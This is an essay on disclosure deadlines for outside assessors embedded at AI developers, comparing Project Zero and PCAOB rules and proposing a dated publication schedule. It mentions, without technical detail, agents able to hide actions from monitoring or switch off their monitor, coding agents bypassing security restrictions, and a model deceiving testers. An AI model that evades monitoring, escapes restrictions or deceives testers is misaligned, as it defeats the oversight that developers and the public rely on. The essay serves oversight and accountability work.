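OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* nevertheless sets no strict timetable for publishing flaws in other companies' software. It gives grounds on which OpenAI may disclose a flaw publicly, and lets OpenAI inform government response teams without the vendor's consent. This flexibility helps volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time, but a large company that has ignored a report for six months deserves it much less.

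Assessors of AI developers can also use a fixed deadline for publication, as security researchers do, but the deadline has to be in their contract. A security researcher can usually study a program without signing anything, whereas an embedded assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement and can publish only if that agreement allows it.

An assessor should also publish less than Project Zero does when the deadline passes without a repair. Project Zero publishes technical details partly because users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature. The public can't repair a developer's internal monitoring, so instructions for evading it would mostly help attackers. The assessor should publish that the fault exists, how serious it is and how long the developer has known about it, which is enough for customers and regulators to act on.

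Project Zero also has a useful way to keep findings from disappearing unnoticed. Since July 2025, within a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. An assessor could publish a similar notice: "One serious finding on monitoring, delivered on 1 March, details due by 30 May." If nothing appeared by 30 May, journalists would know to ask about the missing details.

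### Private criticisms of American audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each inspection report has a public part, which describes audits the firm did badly but doesn't name the clients, and a private part on the firm's system of quality control. In the private part, inspectors might write, for example, that partners supervise junior staff poorly or accept clients' explanations too readily.

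Under the Act, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, though the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.

The rule gives a firm a strong reason to correct its faults and some reason to discuss them candidly with inspectors. But a firm that corrects a serious fault in the eleventh month gets the same permanent secrecy as one that corrects a minor fault in a week. Clients never learn that the fault existed while the firm was auditing them. The PCAOB has also said that it can be satisfied with good progress, so a lack of published criticism doesn't prove that the firm has fixed the problem.

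Publication can also take longer than twelve months. The PCAOB issued its report on the 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008. It published its criticisms of quality control 41 months later, in October 2011, because it first had to judge Deloitte's corrections and the Act sets no deadline for that judgement. Deloitte was the first of the Big Four to have such criticisms published. Among other things, the PCAOB criticised a culture in which auditors relied too much on what clients' managers told them.

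*PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality control. This suggests that clients care about the criticisms, so firms have reason to fear publication.

Some evidence also suggests that auditors changed how they worked. In *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports Influence Audit Client Financial Reporting of Income Tax Accounts?*, Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016) studied criticisms of how firms audited income tax. After the criticisms became public, the affected firms' clients changed how they reported tax, which is consistent with closer checking by their auditors.

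In December 2007 the PCAOB publicly disciplined Deloitte over one audit, which is a different procedure from publishing an inspection report. *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs on the Firm or Improve Its Audit Quality?* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2015) compared Deloitte with the other large firms over the next three years. Deloitte had more trouble keeping and attracting clients, and its fees grew more slowly, but the study could not show that its audits improved.

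These studies probably miss the rule's main benefit. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms private when a firm corrects its faults in time, so researchers who study published criticisms see only the cases where the threat of publication failed. Outsiders can't measure how many firms improved because of the threat.

AI assessors should copy the 12-month rule's incentive to correct faults quickly, but not its permanent secrecy. When a developer corrects a fault quickly, the published report could describe the fault and record that it was corrected, with the date and the assessor's confirmation. The public would still learn what went wrong, and the developer would compare well with a competitor whose report lists a fault as "not corrected".

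### What OpenAI's agreements delay

The protocol for embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes responsible disclosure periods, which let a developer act on a finding before the assessor publishes it. Transluce's terms entitle OpenAI to receive the report before its release, but the published version of those terms does not specify how many days before.

The length of the delay matters in Transluce's case. Its six weeks at OpenAI began in early December and end in mid-January. The two organisations also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI, as quoted by Thezvi, says it would last about eight weeks and include more models, deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests, and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. If the first report is still unpublished in February, OpenAI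 could be reading criticism of itself while deciding how much access to grant next. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to use the delay this way, but Transluce would be in a stronger position if it published the first report before agreeing the terms of the second assessment.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models protects OpenAI's plans and any unannounced capabilities, but it has no end date. If OpenAI never releases a model, the public will never see Transluce's results for it. On a plain reading, a model stops being internal-only when OpenAI releases it, but the published terms do not specify whether Transluce could then publish its earlier results.

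The restriction could hide the most important results, because a developer may keep a model internal because it behaves badly. Its staff might still use that model to write code or to help train the next one. A report limited to released models could be accurate and reassuring while the company's most worrying model was still in use. A better clause would let Transluce publish its results on an internal model after, say, six months, while withholding the model's name, size and capabilities. A competitor would learn very little from a statement such as "One internal model deceived its testers more often than the released models did."

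The board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings, including those on internal models, so managers can't hide bad results from the people who oversee them. But the terms do not require the committee to publish anything or explain what it did. If it decides a problem is under control, the finding goes no further. The agreement for the next assessment could call for a written reply from the committee to Transluce within 30 days, and let Transluce state publicly whether the committee replied.

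Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Apollo will release its findings in two reports, one on whether training rewards models for subverting their developers and the other on testing, internal use and detection. If the first comes out early, readers will not have to wait for the whole project, and Apollo will learn how OpenAI handles redactions before it writes the second. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes the agreement as essential to the pilot. An assessor with that right should make sure it covers delay, so that the assessor can announce that a finished report is waiting and why.

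Developers may also set their own target times for disclosing incidents, separate from the statutory deadlines for reporting to governments. The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose a company promises to disclose serious incidents within 30 days. Its staff notice strange behaviour on 1 June, and managers confirm on 21 June that it was a serious incident. The company must disclose it by 1 July if the clock starts when staff notice the behaviour, but has until 21 July if the clock starts at confirmation. In the second case, it can also gain more time by investigating slowly. An assessor should check when staff noticed and when managers confirmed each past incident, and report the average and longest gaps between those dates.

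### How quickly findings go out of date

A publication delay that suits accounting firms may be far too long for AI. If a finding about GPT-5 from August 2025 had been held for 12 months, it would have come out two months after METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and just before OpenAI released Astra, and most readers would have considered it out of date.

Findings about processes usually stay current longer than findings about models. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months and rewrites its incident procedure every two years. A three-month delay uses up half the time that a finding about the model stays current, but only an eighth of the time for a finding about the procedure. After a year, the model finding is two generations old, but the procedure finding has another year before it is out of date.

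This is one advantage of assessing the company as a whole, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. METR also chose not to tie these reports to public releases, so a developer can't postpone a report by postponing a release.

Old findings about models can still matter. Some customers keep using a model long after its successor appears, and a successor trained in a similar way may have the same fault. An old result can also show that a developer's reassuring statement at release was wrong. Findings about a process can go out of date sooner, because a process can change in weeks. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, CNA reported. Their public summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had changed the system by then, although readers could see which date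 the findings referred to.

The maximum delay should depend on the type of finding. A finding on a current model should be published within about ninety days, because after that it is of little use to customers. A process finding could wait six months if the developer needs that long to correct the fault. For either type, the assessor should state the date on which the finding was true, because a recent publication date can make old evidence look new.

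### Why someone has to check the fix

When publication depends on a fix, the developer has a strong reason to say that it has fixed the problem, and outside readers may have to take its word. In the summer pilot, the assessors found a fault that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said after the pilot that it had patched its production safeguards. This may well be true, but METR and Redwood had not verified it, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's statement what happened to any faults outside production.

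Even honest engineers often fix too little. They may block the exact attack that an assessor demonstrated but leave a close variation open. *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (Stone, 2022) examined 18 software flaws that attackers had used in the first half of 2022 before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. So when assessors check a fix, they should try new versions of the attack, without telling the engineers in advance which ones.

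Advance knowledge can ruin a check of a process too. From 2015 to 2017, people at KPMG, another of the Big Four, used help from current and former PCAOB staff to obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training tests. Inspectors relying on those files would have seen an improvement in quality that KPMG's other audits lacked.

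Checking a process also takes more cases than people expect. Suppose staff broke the incident procedure in 15% of incidents. The developer retrains them, and the assessor finds no breach in the next ten incidents. If the training changed nothing, the chance of ten clean incidents in a row would still be

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20,

or one in five. It takes 19 clean incidents to bring this chance below 5%. A developer with 40 incidents a year would need almost six months to produce them. Unannounced drills can supply extra cases sooner, though staff may take a drill more seriously than a routine incident.

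Six months is too long to keep a finding secret just to confirm a fix. The assessor can publish earlier, say that the developer reports a fix that nobody outside has checked, and add the result of the check later. The check requires a return visit, so the contract should reserve time for one. For a single fault, a few days set aside three to six months after the main assessment would often be enough. If the developer cancels the visit, the assessor should be free to say that the fix remains unverified.

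### A dated schedule for three findings

Suppose an assessor finishes its work inside a developer on Monday 1 March 2027, with three findings:

- Agents can switch off the system that monitors them, and some of those agents have access to the internet.
- Staff ignored the incident procedure in 15% of the past year's incidents.
- The developer trained a model on material very similar to one of its safety tests, so the model's good result means little. The developer says that the paragraph explaining this would reveal a trade secret.

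The illustrative schedule below assumes that the contract already contains these dates and rights. Suitable intervals would vary by company.

| | Urgent danger: monitoring | Process fault: incidents | Trade-secret dispute: safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipients | Head of security and chief executive on 1 March; board safety committee on 2 March | Head of incident response and board safety committee on 1 March | Developer's legal team on 1 March; board safety committee gets the full paragraph on the same day |
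| Developer's deadline | Contain the danger by 4 March, by suspending the affected agents if necessary | Correct the procedure and retrain staff by 31 March | By 15 March, name the secret and propose another wording |
| Check | On 5 March the assessor repeats the attack and tries variations; it returns in May to test the permanent fix | The assessor reviews all incidents from April to September and runs two unannounced drills | An outside expert decides by 22 March; a colleague checks that any new wording keeps the finding |
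| Public release | A short notice on 15 March; a fuller account by 30 May | A report on 1 June says that the fix is unchecked; an update on 31 October gives the result | The finding appears in the report of 1 June |
| If the developer does nothing | On 5 March the assessor tells the state authorities; on 30 May it publishes without the method of attack | The report of 1 June says that the fault remains | The original paragraph appears on 1 June |

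The monitoring fault needs two deadlines because the developer can contain the danger within three days by suspending some agents, but may need weeks to rebuild the monitor. The public notice on 15 March discloses only that a serious fault exists, whether the developer has contained it, and when more information will follow. If other developers use similar monitoring, the assessor should ask for permission to warn them before 30 May, because the developer's repair will not fix their systems.

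The fault in the incident procedure is less urgent, so the developer gets a month to correct it and another two months before publication. Correcting the fault won't keep the finding from being published, as it could for an American audit firm, but it can change what readers learn on 31 October. At 40 incidents a year, the assessor should have about 20 to review by the end of September, just enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck if it finds no problems in any of them.

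In the dispute over the safety test, the developer has nothing to repair, so a longer delay would not help anyone. The expert needs to decide only whether the paragraph reveals a secret. If it does, the report can say that "the model had seen material very similar to the test, so its result is not reliable evidence", and leave out how the material entered training. If the expert misses the deadline, the report should still appear on 1 June, with that shorter sentence and a note that the rest is in dispute, because one contested paragraph should never delay the other findings.

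The contract should say that the assessor *will* publish on these dates, not just that it *may*. An assessor that is only allowed to publish has to decide each time whether to annoy a company whose invitation it needs. If publication is automatic, the developer has less reason to take it as a hostile act, and the assessor has less reason to keep quiet. Project Zero applies its deadlines to Google's own products for much the same reason, since other vendors have little basis for complaining of unfair treatment when the same rule applies to everyone.
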